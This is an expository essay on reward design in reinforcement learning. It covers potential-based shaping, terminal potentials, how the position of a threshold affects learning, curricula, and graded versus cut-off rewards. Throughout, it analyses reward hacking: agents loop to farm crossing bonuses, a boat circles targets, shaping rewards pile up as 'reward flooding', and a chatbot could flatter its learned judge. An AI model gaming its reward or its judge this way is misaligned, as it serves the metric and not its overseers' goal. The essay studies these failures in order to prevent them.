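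This argument covers tasks that end and bonuses F that depend only on the states before and after a step. Suppose that, from every state s, all routes to the end collect the same discounted total of bonuses, −Φ(s). The bonus for a step from s to s′ plus γ times the total from s′ must equal the total from s, so F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form. If a bonus isn't potential-based, two routes from some state must therefore collect different totals. We can then construct a task in which the route with the smaller bonus is better, but by less than the difference in bonuses, so the agent takes the wrong route.

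A designer who knows enough about the task can sometimes safely use a bonus that isn't derived from a potential. The crossing bonus of 1 changes the best policy when finishing is worth 10, but not when it is worth 100, because a two-step delay then lowers the discounted value of finishing by 1.99, more than the bonus adds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that leave a given task's best policies unchanged. But checking a particular bonus requires knowledge of rewards, delays and possible loops that designers often lack. They can skip this check by deriving the bonus from a potential.

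### The end of an episode

Telescoping leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which doesn't vanish in a finite episode. Suppose finishing the task below the cut-off is worth 10 and finishing above it 9.5. If the program leaves the final potential at 1 above the cut-off, finishing there earns an extra 0.99 and becomes the better choice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual rule, from Grześ (2017), that the potential of every terminal state must be zero. The end of the episode then subtracts the potential the agent has accumulated, so the two ways of finishing are worth 10 and 9.5 again.

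Programmers can easily get this wrong when an episode ends at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar distinguish a terminal state, such as the goal, from the state the agent is in when time runs out, where they calculate the potential as usual. With 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a ten-step limit, it could be as much as about 90%, enough to affect which policy is best.

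The zero rule can also make a fatal step look attractive. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which is negative everywhere except at the end. Any step into a terminal state, including lava, then earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is never the best policy, because the shaping total is the same whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal. But an agent early in training that responds mostly to immediate rewards has not learned this yet. In their experiments, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

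### Shaping as a first guess

The choice of potential matters for learning speed. Many algorithms store a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action in that state. Wiewiora compared two such learners, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives none but starts with every Q-value raised by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. Both learners' errors include γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comes from the extra reward in the first learner and from the starting Q-values in the second.

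They also behave alike, because the extra Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state and most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values. Shaping therefore works like an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience can correct. If the guess is the true best value of every state, the shaped values are all zero and, as Klassen notes, learning becomes easy. If the guess is poor, learning can take longer than without shaping. Wiewiora mentions that an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal.

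The theorem doesn't require the true potential, since any function of the state preserves the best policies. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns web agents, argues that exact shaping is rarely practical in large environments because the true potentials are unknown, and accepts a weaker guarantee. This argument misunderstands the requirement, because the designer of a web agent only lacks a potential that helps. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* obtains such a potential from a model that interprets images and text, and improves it during training. The guarantee holds even when the potential changes over time, according to earlier work that the paper cites.

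The guarantee also depends on the original reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. That explanation is incomplete, because the points from targets were the main reward, not a supplement to a reward for finishing. Turning them into a potential would have made circling worthless, but it would also have left the agent with little reason to finish. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for medical treatment, deliberately gives up the guarantee for a similar reason. Its original reward depends on whether the patient dies, which doesn't fully define good care, so it uses potentials based on changes in the patient's health to alter the objective.

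### Two tests in grid worlds

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested shaping on an agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid, including the border, to reach a goal in the opposite corner. In one task a wall with a single gap blocks its way, and in the other a line of lava does. The agent sees only a small area around itself. The researchers registered their tests in advance and completed 160 training runs, with ten random seeds per condition.

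One of the bonuses rewarded getting closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away, as in the first bicycle experiments. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, which is unsurprising because moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares is worth more than reaching the goal. Each back-and-forth takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it forever is worth about 2.0 after discounting, compared with roughly 0.8 for reaching the goal in 20 steps.

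Proper shaping did better, but only with a good measure of distance. In the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable route than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance has the same theoretical guarantee but made no detectable difference, perhaps because a straight line to the goal can run through the lava.

Under proper shaping, a few agents with the smaller field of view in the wall task also went round in circles and never learned, even though they had the better potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small positive reward agents get for standing still when the potential is negative. They added a constant to the potential so that standing still gave a small negative reward, but the loops remained, so the positive reward can't be the whole explanation. The theorem shows that looping can't be the best policy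 when finishing is better, but an agent can still get stuck in a loop while learning.

Shaping rewards can work well without the guarantee too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for similar grid tasks and revise them after short training runs. The rewards did not have to be potential-based. In a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. But one of the two common faults in the model's first attempts was "reward flooding", in which shaping rewards pile up without the agent completing the task. In a simpler lava task, the unrevised rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied a lot between seeds. Wang and colleagues' program flags a reward function if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while fewer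 than 20% of episodes succeed. They call this a rule of thumb, not proof of reward hacking, but the check needs little computation and would probably catch most crossing loops.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but its results depended much less on the size of the shaping terms. This fits the theorem, under which multiplying a potential by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The same change to an ordinary bonus can push it past an indifference point.

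### Simpler repairs

Designers often prefer to patch the crossing bonus. The table compares three patches against potential-based shaping for an agent that is just below the cut-off and has a discount factor of 0.99.

| Rule | Looping forever | Crossing once and staying above |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 for every upward crossing | 50.3 | 1 |
| Bonus of 1 once per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus of 1 up, charge of 1 down | 0.5 | 1 |
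| Separate cut-offs, one loop per 20 steps | 5.5 | 1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 |

Giving the bonus only once per episode is the easiest fix and removes the loop. Wang and colleagues point out that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the agent can finish a task worth 10 in ten steps, or in fourteen if it crosses the cut-off on the way. After discounting, the direct route is worth about 9.0 and the detour 8.7, but a bonus of 1 on the fifth step raises the detour to about 9.6. The agent must also be able to observe whether it has already received the bonus. Otherwise, the same crossing will be rewarded on some occasions and not on others, for no reason the agent can detect. In a task that runs indefinitely, the agent would receive the bonus only once, so it would provide no lasting guidance.

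A designer can turn a one-time bonus into a potential. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The state recorded how many flags the agent had, and the potential was minus an estimate of the remaining steps. If the whole trip takes about 50 steps, this potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The agent can't lose a flag, so it can't collect the same reward twice, and the shaping rewards add up to 45 on every route to the goal.

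Penalizing the agent for crossing back below the cut-off is almost the same as shaping. Without discounting, the two are identical if the agent also loses the bonus when it finishes above the cut-off. With discounting, each loop earns 0.01 because the penalty arrives a step later than the bonus, but that is too little to justify delaying a task worth 10. The penalty has to be about as large as the bonus. With a penalty of 0.5, looping is worth about 25 and the agent once again stops finishing the task. If the penalty is much larger than the bonus and the quantity fluctuates by itself, an agent that expects to slip back will avoid crossing at all.

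A thermostat-like rule with separate cut-offs might reward the agent when the temperature rises past 18 degrees, but reward it again only after the temperature has fallen below 16. This works well against noise, since a reading that flickers around 18 no longer triggers rewards, but it only slows down a deliberate loop. At one loop per 20 steps, looping is worth 5.5, which is less than a task worth 10 but more than a task worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same loop is worth about 50. The boat's targets had a similar delay because they took time to reappear, and the agent adjusted its circle to match. A bonus that fades as the event becomes common would have made each lap of the lagoon less rewarding than the last.

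## How does the position of a threshold change what an agent learns?

Potential-based shaping stops an agent from gaining reward by looping, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Even when the reward comes only once, at the end of an episode, an agent can learn quickly or learn almost nothing from the same kind of reward, depending on how far the threshold is from what the agent can already do.

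### The learning signal

Suppose an agent's score on each attempt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of a 1-or-0 threshold reward is still the tail probability at the cut-off τ.

If training raises the average by a small amount δ, the whole curve moves up by δ. The only attempts that turn from failures into successes are those that used to fall short by less than δ. Their share is about δ times the height of the curve at the cut-off, so the gain per unit of improvement is the normal density at τ:

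d/dμ P(score > τ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(τ − μ)²/(2σ²))

Policy-gradient methods learn by following the slope of the success rate with respect to the agent's average score. This slope is steepest when the threshold equals the agent's current average, so that half of all attempts succeed. If scores are normally distributed, the slope is weaker by a factor of exp(4.5), or about 90, when the threshold is three standard deviations from the average.

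The table shows how this affects training time, assuming that the agent's spread stays constant and that the agent would improve by one spread a day if the signal were always at full strength.

| Cut-off above the current average | Success rate | Signal, relative to its maximum | Days until the average reaches the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 spread | 16% | 61% | 1.2 |
| 2 spreads | 2.3% | 14% | 4.7 |
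| 3 spreads | 0.13% | 1.1% | 35 |
| 4 spreads | 0.003% | 0.03% | 806 |

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same steep growth in learning time in a slightly different model. The agent picks one number per episode and earns a reward if it is near a target. If the reward falls off gradually with distance, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, so starting a hundred times farther away makes little difference. If the reward is a narrow bump around the target, learning time grows roughly exponentially with the square of the starting distance.

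The formula is symmetric, so a cut-off three spreads below the average gives as weak a signal as one three spreads above it. But the agent has to estimate the slope from samples, and the plain policy-gradient rule needs far more of them for the low cut-off than for the high one. With the cut-off at the average, the typical error in the estimate shrinks to the size of the slope after about two attempts. With the cut-off three spreads above the average, this takes about 750 attempts. Three spreads below, it takes about 50,000, because nearly every attempt earns 1 and the rule reinforces good and bad attempts alike. Subtracting the average reward first, as many implementations do, reduces the 50,000 to about 750.

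The spread of an agent's scores also affects how strong a learning signal it gets. If the cut-off is three points above the average, an agent with a spread of three points gets a signal 18 times as strong as one with a spread of one point. This is one reason to make an agent explore widely early in training, although an agent can also learn to be erratic because that helps it reach the cut-off.

### When improvement costs effort

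So far, the agent has faced no penalty for improving. Suppose that success earns a reward of 10 and that each spread of improvement carries a penalty of 1 for fuel or effort. At the cut-off, improving adds expected reward at a rate of 4.0 per spread, so the agent gains by improving. Two spreads below, the rate is only 0.54, and the agent gains by trying less. The added reward equals the penalty 1.66 spreads from the cut-off.

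An agent that starts two spreads below the cut-off therefore drifts away from it, even though climbing to 1.66 spreads above it would raise its total from 0.2 to 5.9. Vastola and colleagues found this in their own model, which also penalizes effort, and call it "quitting".

By contrast, an agent that starts far above the cut-off is nearly certain to succeed, so it reduces its effort until it is only 1.66 spreads above, where it still passes 95% of the time. The cut-off therefore sets the agent's final performance. Raising the cut-off by one spread improves that performance by one spread, provided that the agent starts close enough to reach the new level.

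### The RL perceptron

Patel, Lee and colleagues studied a model in which improvement takes no effort but the position of the cut-off still affects the result (*RL Perceptron*, 2025; released earlier as a preprint, *The RL Perceptron*, 2023). A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total.

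The model has two perceptrons, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights, and its answers count as correct. The student starts with random weights and has to learn to give the same answers.

1. The student sees T observations, one after another. Each is a list of random numbers, 900 of them in the simulations.
2. It makes one choice per observation, such as left or right.
3. At the end it earns a reward if at least n of its T choices were correct. It never finds out which ones.
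4. After a reward, the student changes its weights to make all T choices firmer, including any wrong ones. Without a reward, it changes nothing.

With many inputs the randomness averages out, so Patel and colleagues could describe the student's progress with two differential equations, which closely matched their simulations. For episodes of 13 choices, a lower threshold n made learning start sooner but reduced final accuracy. With a high n, the student learned little for a long time, then improved quickly and finished closer to the teacher.

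The slow start follows from the same kind of slope as before. If the student gets each choice right with probability P, its chance of getting at least n right rises with P at the rate

T × C(T − 1, n − 1) × Pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − P)ᵀ⁻ⁿ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. An untrained student guesses, so P is one half, and for T = 13 the rate is proportional to C(12, n − 1). The last column of the next table follows from the update rule for a student whose weights keep a fixed overall length, with a learning rate of 1.

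| Correct choices required, out of 13 | Episodes rewarded at first | Initial signal, relative to the strictest rule | Final share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 924 | 30% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 220 | 18% |
| 13 | 0.012% | 1 | 9% |

The lax student ends up worse because its performance soon rises far above its cut-off. Suppose a student gets 95% of its choices right. If the rule requires 10 of 13, the student earns a reward in 99.7% of episodes, and the average rewarded episode contains 0.64 mistakes, which the update reinforces along with the correct choices. If the rule requires all 13, the student earns a reward in 51% of episodes and never reinforces a mistake. Every update also moves the weights in random directions, and the lax student's signal is too weak to make up for this.

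The best policy is the same under all of these rules, because a student that copied the teacher perfectly would earn the reward in every episode. The trade-off comes from the learning process, so it doesn't quite fit the theorem Patel and colleagues relate it to, that arbitrary shaping can change the best policy. Smaller learning steps therefore help. Patel and colleagues found that gradually lowering the learning rate improved accuracy when the weights had a fixed length.

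The model leaves out a lot. The student's choices don't affect what it sees next, and there is always exactly one correct answer.

### What a penalty for failure does

If all 13 choices must be correct, an untrained student fails 8,191 times out of 8,192 on average, and without a penalty it learns nothing from those failures. Patel and colleagues found that a small penalty for failing sped up this slow early learning, but a larger one created a second, much worse level of accuracy at which the student could get stuck.

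Successes move the student towards the teacher, but they are rare until the student is good. With a penalty, almost every episode also disturbs the weights at random, however little the student has learned. Only a good student succeeds often enough to overcome this disturbance. For T = 13, a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.3 and weights of fixed length, the equations have two stable levels of accuracy, at about 52% and 91%. Patel and colleagues call this the "hybrid-hard" region, and a student that starts from random weights usually settles at the lower level. In their simulations, chance occasionally let a student escape to the higher one, so results varied widely between runs.

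The range of safe penalties can be narrow. In a version with eight choices and weights that can grow freely, the student always learned the teacher's policy when there was no penalty. At a penalty of 0.045, the result depended on where the student started. At 0.05, a twentieth of the reward, it learned a worse policy from every starting point. Just below the critical size, a penalty also slows learning instead of speeding it up. This could partly explain why the large fixed penalty did so badly in Wu and colleagues' data-harvesting experiment, although their agents and algorithm were much more complicated.

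### Bossfight and Pong

Patel and colleagues tested the trade-off in two video games. In their version of Bossfight, the agent can't defeat the enemy and wins by surviving for 100 steps. It moves left or right to dodge projectiles, and asteroids at both edges stop it from hiding in a corner. Some agents trained with one life, and others trained with four, so they could survive three hits.

The agents with four lives learned faster, but those with one life eventually overtook them. The one-life agents' networks also gave more weight to incoming projectiles. The averages come from ten training runs per condition, and all agents had one life during testing. This favours the agents trained with one life, though it's a reasonable test if the aim is to avoid being hit at all.

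The Pong results are less complete. The agent earned a reward only if it kept returning the ball for a required time of 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps. Longer requirements made learning slower, as expected. Later in training, the 70-step agents were improving faster than the 50-step agents, which were improving faster than the 30-step agents. But the 90-step agents had not overtaken the 70-step agents when training stopped, and they still weren't earning the reward regularly. Patel and colleagues expect that the 90-step agents would have overtaken the others with more training, but lacked the computing time to try it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that strict cut-offs slow learning, but only partly supports the claim that they lead to better final performance.

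The result also depends on whether training is measured in episodes or game steps. With steps as the measure, the strict agents' disadvantage in speed was larger and the differences in performance were smaller. Episodes are the better measure when someone has to carry a robot back to its starting place after every attempt, and steps are better when each one takes a lot of computation to simulate.

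### A language model and four similarity cut-offs

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, report results for several cut-offs in a more realistic task. A language model with about seven billion parameters has to work out what a simulated user likes in films. It asks the user to compare pairs of films, then estimates how much weight the user gives to each attribute. The model gets a reward of 1 if the similarity between its estimate and the true weights exceeds a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

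| Cut-off | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after training | 55.3 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 4.3 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a cut-off of 0.95 makes rewards so rare that the model can't learn. The density formula makes this plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The score is the percentage of test cases with similarity above a cut-off. If the test cut-off rose with the training cut-off, the score would fall even if training had no effect. The same model could produce all four scores if 55% of its answers were above 0.85, 42% above 0.88, 34% above 0.90 and 4% above 0.95.

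Zou and colleagues don't state which cut-off they used to score each model, but two details suggest it was the one used in training. They use 0.88 for the main score and present the comparison as a check on how sensitive that score is to the cut-off. The same language model also scores 23.7 at a cut-off of 0.88 without any training, so if the model trained at 0.95 had been scored at 0.88, training would have reduced its score from 23.7 to 4.3. That could happen, since rewards collapsed during training in some of their other runs, but scoring at 0.95 is a simpler explanation. At least part of the fall is therefore probably an artefact of the scoring cut-off.

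Scoring all four trained models at all four cut-offs would settle the question. Ramasubramanian and colleagues made this kind of comparison for locating objects in images. They found that a policy trained on a lax cut-off did as well as the others at that cut-off but much worse at stricter ones.

Zou and colleagues also didn't test the other side of the trade-off. They warn that with a cut-off below 0.80 the model would earn the reward almost every time, but the lowest of the four cut-offs they compared was 0.85.

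### Raising the bar during training

If the signal is strongest when the cut-off equals current performance, the obvious approach is to raise the cut-off as the agent improves. The agent in the first table improves by four spreads in about 4.8 days if the cut-off rises by one spread each time the average catches up. The same improvement takes about 9.5 days with two jumps of two spreads, and 806 days with a single jump of four.

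Patel and colleagues calculated the best schedule of episode lengths for a student that must get every choice in an episode right, which makes longer episodes a stricter test. When the length of the student's weight vector was fixed, the ideal episode length grew steadily as the student improved, and this schedule did better than the fixed episode lengths they compared it with. When the weights could grow freely, the ideal episode length rose much more slowly and showed no clear trend. Vastola and colleagues found that a curriculum, a planned change in difficulty during training, made little difference when the reward gave useful feedback everywhere. With a narrow reward, the agent could need a curriculum to learn at all, especially when effort gave it a reason to quit.

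Large jumps in difficulty are the main danger. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, with a reward only for the final result. It finds that progress carries over from each level to the next if the levels are close together, while large gaps lead to long periods without progress, followed by sudden improvement. A designer who isn't sure when to raise the threshold might therefore do better to include several levels of difficulty from the beginning.

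Tying the cut-off to the agent's best result so far is also risky, because records depend partly on luck. The best of 100 attempts by an agent that isn't improving is typically about 2.5 spreads above its average. At that cut-off, the agent succeeds about once in 160 attempts and gets 4% of the full signal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a related problem in methods that imitate only the attempts whose total reward exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes each improvement larger up to a point, after which average performance can fall because the agent copies attempts that succeeded by chance.

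Ranked reward, an earlier scheme, is less strict. It gives the agent +1 for beating the 75th percentile of its recent results and −1 otherwise. About a quarter of attempts then succeed, and for normally distributed scores the learning signal stays at 80% of its maximum.

Nath, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *SIBRE*, also compare the agent with its own past, but their reward is continuous. At the end of an episode with ordinary total reward G, the agent receives G − h, where h is a threshold that follows its recent results:

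h ← h + β(G − h)

If the threshold h is 50 and β is 0.1, a score of 60 earns 10 and raises the threshold to 51. The same score earns nothing once the threshold has reached 60. The value of h mainly affects the noise in the learning signal. Unlike a binary cut-off, it has little effect on the average signal, because subtracting the same number from every attempt's reward doesn't change which attempts are better.

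The threshold also falls if the agent gets worse, but the agent can't gain extra reward by doing badly and then recovering. Each final reward equals the change in h divided by β, so the rewards for a fall and a recovery cancel, as rewards around a loop do under potential-based shaping.

Nath and colleagues prove that an algorithm that finds the best policy under ordinary rewards also does so under theirs, provided it trains enough between threshold updates. But the proof assumes that the best policy under the new reward also has the highest ordinary return, and this isn't always true. The agent still receives the ordinary reward for each step before the last, and G counts those rewards a second time. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, one exit adds 4 after 10 steps, and another adds 5.5 after 22. The ordinary returns are 3.0 and 3.3, so the distant exit is better. Under SIBRE, the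 totals before subtracting h are 2.1 and 1.2, so the near exit scores higher.

This wouldn't have mattered much in their grid tests, which had only one goal. Agents with SIBRE learned faster in a task that required finding a key and opening a door, and slightly faster in one with connected rooms. In the key task, the threshold had to follow results quickly, and small values of β did worse, while β made little difference in the rooms task. Nath and colleagues chose β for each task from these same comparisons, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They also report faster learning in three Atari games. In two of them, the program limited the ordinary agents' rewards to between −1 and 1 but not the SIBRE agents' rewards, so the moving threshold may not explain the whole difference.

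A designer who adds new stages must also decide how much reward the completed ones should give. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes a robot that had to reach four positions in sequence. When completed stages kept their full reward, the robot was stuck at the third stage for about 3,000 training iterations, because the first small rewards from the fourth were hard to notice beside the large ones it was already getting. When completed stages dropped to the minimum reward, the robot never got past the first stage, because moving on meant giving up a reward it had learned to get for one it couldn't get yet. The paper's method, which adjusts the stage rewards during training, did better than both.

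Designers can also keep a strict cut-off fixed and improve the agent before training with that cut-off begins. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, add a stage to the RL perceptron in which the student first learns from the correct answer to every choice. This shortened the slow start under the strict rule, both in the perceptron and in a small language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. In the perceptron with weights of fixed length and well-chosen learning rates, a longer first stage also improved final accuracy. This approach needs no schedule for moving the cut-off, but it requires correct answers for the first stage.

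## Is a graded reward better than a threshold?

A designer can remove the cut-off instead of moving it, and reward the measured quantity itself. The benefit depends on how much the designer cares about differences between outcomes on the same side of the cut-off.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues studied the question with a network that draws a box around an object in a photograph. The network samples the box's centre, width and height. Its reward is the overlap with the correct box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

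Suppose the correct box is a square with sides of 100 pixels, and the network draws a square of the right size but d pixels too far to one side. The overlap is (100 − d)/(100 + d). The square can be off by up to 33 pixels with a cut-off at 0.5, 14 pixels with a cut-off at 0.75, and 5 pixels with a cut-off at 0.9. The table compares two hypothetical networks whose box positions both have a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

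| Average position | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels off | 99.99% | 44% | 3% | 0.74 |
| Centred | 100% | 99.6% | 71% | 0.92 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the first network fails about once in 8,000 attempts, so it gains almost nothing by centring its boxes. Centring them would raise the graded reward by 0.18. A cut-off at 0.75 would provide much of the same incentive, because the network would keep improving until nearly all its boxes were within 14 pixels. This arithmetic predicts the weakness at stricter levels that Ramasubramanian and colleagues found after training on a lax cut-off.

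This suggests using a graded reward when the measure is the goal itself, and a cut-off when small differences in the measure are noise or the agent can game them. The rule works for the boxes, where overlap is what the designer wants, but it works less well elsewhere.

### A graded reward for the right thing can still fail

In another experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a language model rewrote slow computer programs to make them faster. A program with wrong output earned 0, and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speed-up over the original, so copying the original earned 1. Speed was the goal, and the researchers measured it in a simulator to avoid timing noise, so by the rule a graded reward should have worked well.

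Before training, 74.4% of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. After training with GRPO or RLOO, two widely used policy-gradient methods, the model mostly copied its input. Over 98% of its programs were correct, and its average reward settled just below 1.

The starting figures make this unsurprising. If the 23.5% were all copies, only about one in 36 of the other attempts produced a faster program, and those programs would have had to run 36 times as fast, on average, for rewriting to match copying. But copying wasn't the best policy. With the same reward function, a training method that gives extra weight to rare high rewards reached an average of 2.92, so the fault was in the learning process.

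A cut-off that rewarded only faster programs would have made copying worthless, but it would also have given the model less to learn from. GRPO and RLOO sample several attempts at each problem, 16 in this experiment, and reinforce those that score above the others. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 2.1%, about 71% of groups of 16 would contain no success.

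Verma (2026) calls this "advantage collapse" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors. The problem also appears when success rates are high, since a model that succeeds 99% of the time gets identical rewards in 85% of its groups of 16. Graded rewards rarely tie, so the model can learn something from almost every group. Verma therefore recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero.

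### Noise is a weaker reason for a cut-off than it seems

When scores contain ordinary measurement noise, a cut-off usually makes two policies harder to tell apart than a graded reward does, because it ignores differences between outcomes on the same side of it. Suppose two policies have true scores of 0.68 and 0.72, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a cut-off at 0.70, the policies pass 34% and 66% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 1.5 times as many measurements as it would with the graded scores. With a cut-off at 0.80, it takes about nine times as many, because both policies nearly always fail.

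Some learning algorithms, however, give a cut-off an advantage. GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their spread within the group, so four answers with scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.82 produce updates of the same size as four answers with scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the differences in the first group are noise, the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction. A cut-off at 0.5 would give all four of those answers a reward of 1 and produce no update. Removing the division would also help, without discarding any information.

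Dong (2025), in *Analytical coarse grained potential parameterization by Reinforcement Learning for anisotropic cellulose*, used cut-offs in a noisy task. The agent chose 17 coefficients for a simplified computer model of cellulose crystals, and simulations then tested whether the model was as stiff, strong and tough as a detailed one. For each property, the match between the simulated value y and the reference value y₀ was

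m = 1/(1 + |y − y₀|/y₀)

An error of 10% gives a match of 0.91, and an error of 50% gives 0.67. Matches below a threshold counted as zero, while those above it kept their graded value.

Training without the thresholds gave a higher average reward and almost the same best reward. With the thresholds, the agent found good coefficients sooner, particularly in the first 200 trials. That matters when one trial takes four minutes and the whole training takes about 40 days. But the run without thresholds also used the average of the strength and toughness scores instead of the lower one, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference. Both changes could only raise the score of a given set of coefficients, so neither made high scores easier to reach in the run with thresholds.

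Noise doesn't explain the benefit well. Dong ran each test of strength and toughness only once per trial. The standard errors from 100 repeated simulations of the finished model imply that a single measurement of toughness in the diagonal direction typically varies by about 23%. Near a threshold, that variation can reduce the reward for a fairly good match to zero, which amplifies the noise.

A likelier explanation is that Dong needed only one excellent set of coefficients and could discard the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a match of 0.85 earns a reward of 0.85 but a match of 0.75 earns 0, so a promising set stands out more clearly. The low average reward during the search did no harm. The choice of search algorithm also mattered. A common alternative, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, found no high-scoring coefficients in 1,024 trials with the thresholds in place.

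### Gaming

The case for a threshold looks stronger when the agent can raise its score without doing better. Verma describes a search agent, a language model that looks up information before it answers. One of its rewards was F1, a graded score that in question answering usually measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Adding F1 was one of the changes that raised performance above an early plateau. But training on F1 alone eventually collapsed, while training on several rewards did not. Without rewards for its behaviour, the agent also made a great many needless tool calls.

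We can learn little about cut-offs from this, because the remedy was to add rewards for things F1 didn't measure. A reward of 1 for every F1 score above 0.8 wouldn't have penalized needless tool calls either. F1 is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since an answer can share most of its words with the correct one and still give the wrong year.

Adding rewards gave the agent more to exploit, and Verma then gated the reward on correctness. Suppose an answer can earn 0.5 for being correct and 0.5 for neat formatting and few tool calls. If the two parts are simply added, a wrong answer can still earn 0.5, but it earns nothing if the second part counts only when the answer is correct. The gate applies a threshold to correctness, the part that matters most, and leaves the rest graded. Verma's results come from a small set of runs, and according to the book, the ranking in one comparison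 changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used a yes-or-no reward to train a companion chatbot to respond with empathy, a quality that is much harder to define. For each conversation, another language model had written a reference reply rated 3 out of 5 for quality. The chatbot earned a reward of 1 only if a learned reward model preferred its reply to the reference.

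A cut-off of this kind limits how much the chatbot can gain by gaming the judge. Suppose the judge scores flattery as empathy, gives the reference 6 out of 10, and would give an honest reply 5. If the reward is the score itself, flattery can keep raising it to 10. If the reward depends on beating the reference, flattery stops helping soon after 6, once the chatbot's replies reliably win. The cut-off doesn't prevent gaming, because the first point gained through flattery still earns as much as a point of real improvement and is probably easier to produce. It also removes the reward for becoming much more empathetic than the reference.

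A judge can also make errors that neither a graded reward nor a threshold can fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a second judge to tell human replies from machine-written ones. When they trained it without the preceding conversation, it rewarded replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. They fixed this by changing the judge's training data.

### When the differences don't matter

Two studies of machine control give stronger support for cut-offs, for a reason that isn't part of the rule. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, Wulff and Lasheen (2026) trained agents to tune a particle accelerator at CERN. The accelerator splits each bunch of protons into three, and the agents adjust its radio-frequency fields until the three new bunches match. A loss measures how much the bunches differ in shape.

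The reward was stepwise. Each adjustment brought a penalty that was fixed within a band of loss values and smaller in lower bands. Reaching the target gave a reward of 100 and ended the episode, while leaving the range of settings covered by the simulation gave −5. Wulff and Lasheen tried several rewards and report that this one converged faster than comparable continuous ones. In 50 simulated tests, the agent that adjusted the phases always reached the target, in 3.6 steps on average.

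The loss measures something the operators want, so the rule would recommend a graded reward here. But the operators mainly want a beam that meets the target soon. Further improvement matters little to them, and on the real machine every extra adjustment means waiting for another cycle. The true objective is therefore close to a step function. Because every band short of the target has a negative reward, the agent can't gain by waiting in one of the better bands. Wulff and Lasheen tuned the bands and their rewards by experiment, which may have helped the staircase reward in the comparison.

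Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, kept most of the reward graded and put a cut-off in a penalty. Their drone picks up objects with a hook, and they wanted to discourage jerky flight. They penalised changes between one action and the next, but only beyond a tolerance band:

penalty = λ × max(0, |change in action| − b)

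This formula is for one control, such as thrust. The band b was 0.12 in the full task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The drone can adjust its flight without penalty inside the band, and outside it the penalty grows with the size of the change.

Jin and colleagues tested the band on the hooking part of the task, with three values of λ:

| Weight of the penalty | With a tolerance band | Without one |
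|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Succeeds | Succeeds, but unstable later |
| 0.2 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2.0 | Succeeds | Fails |

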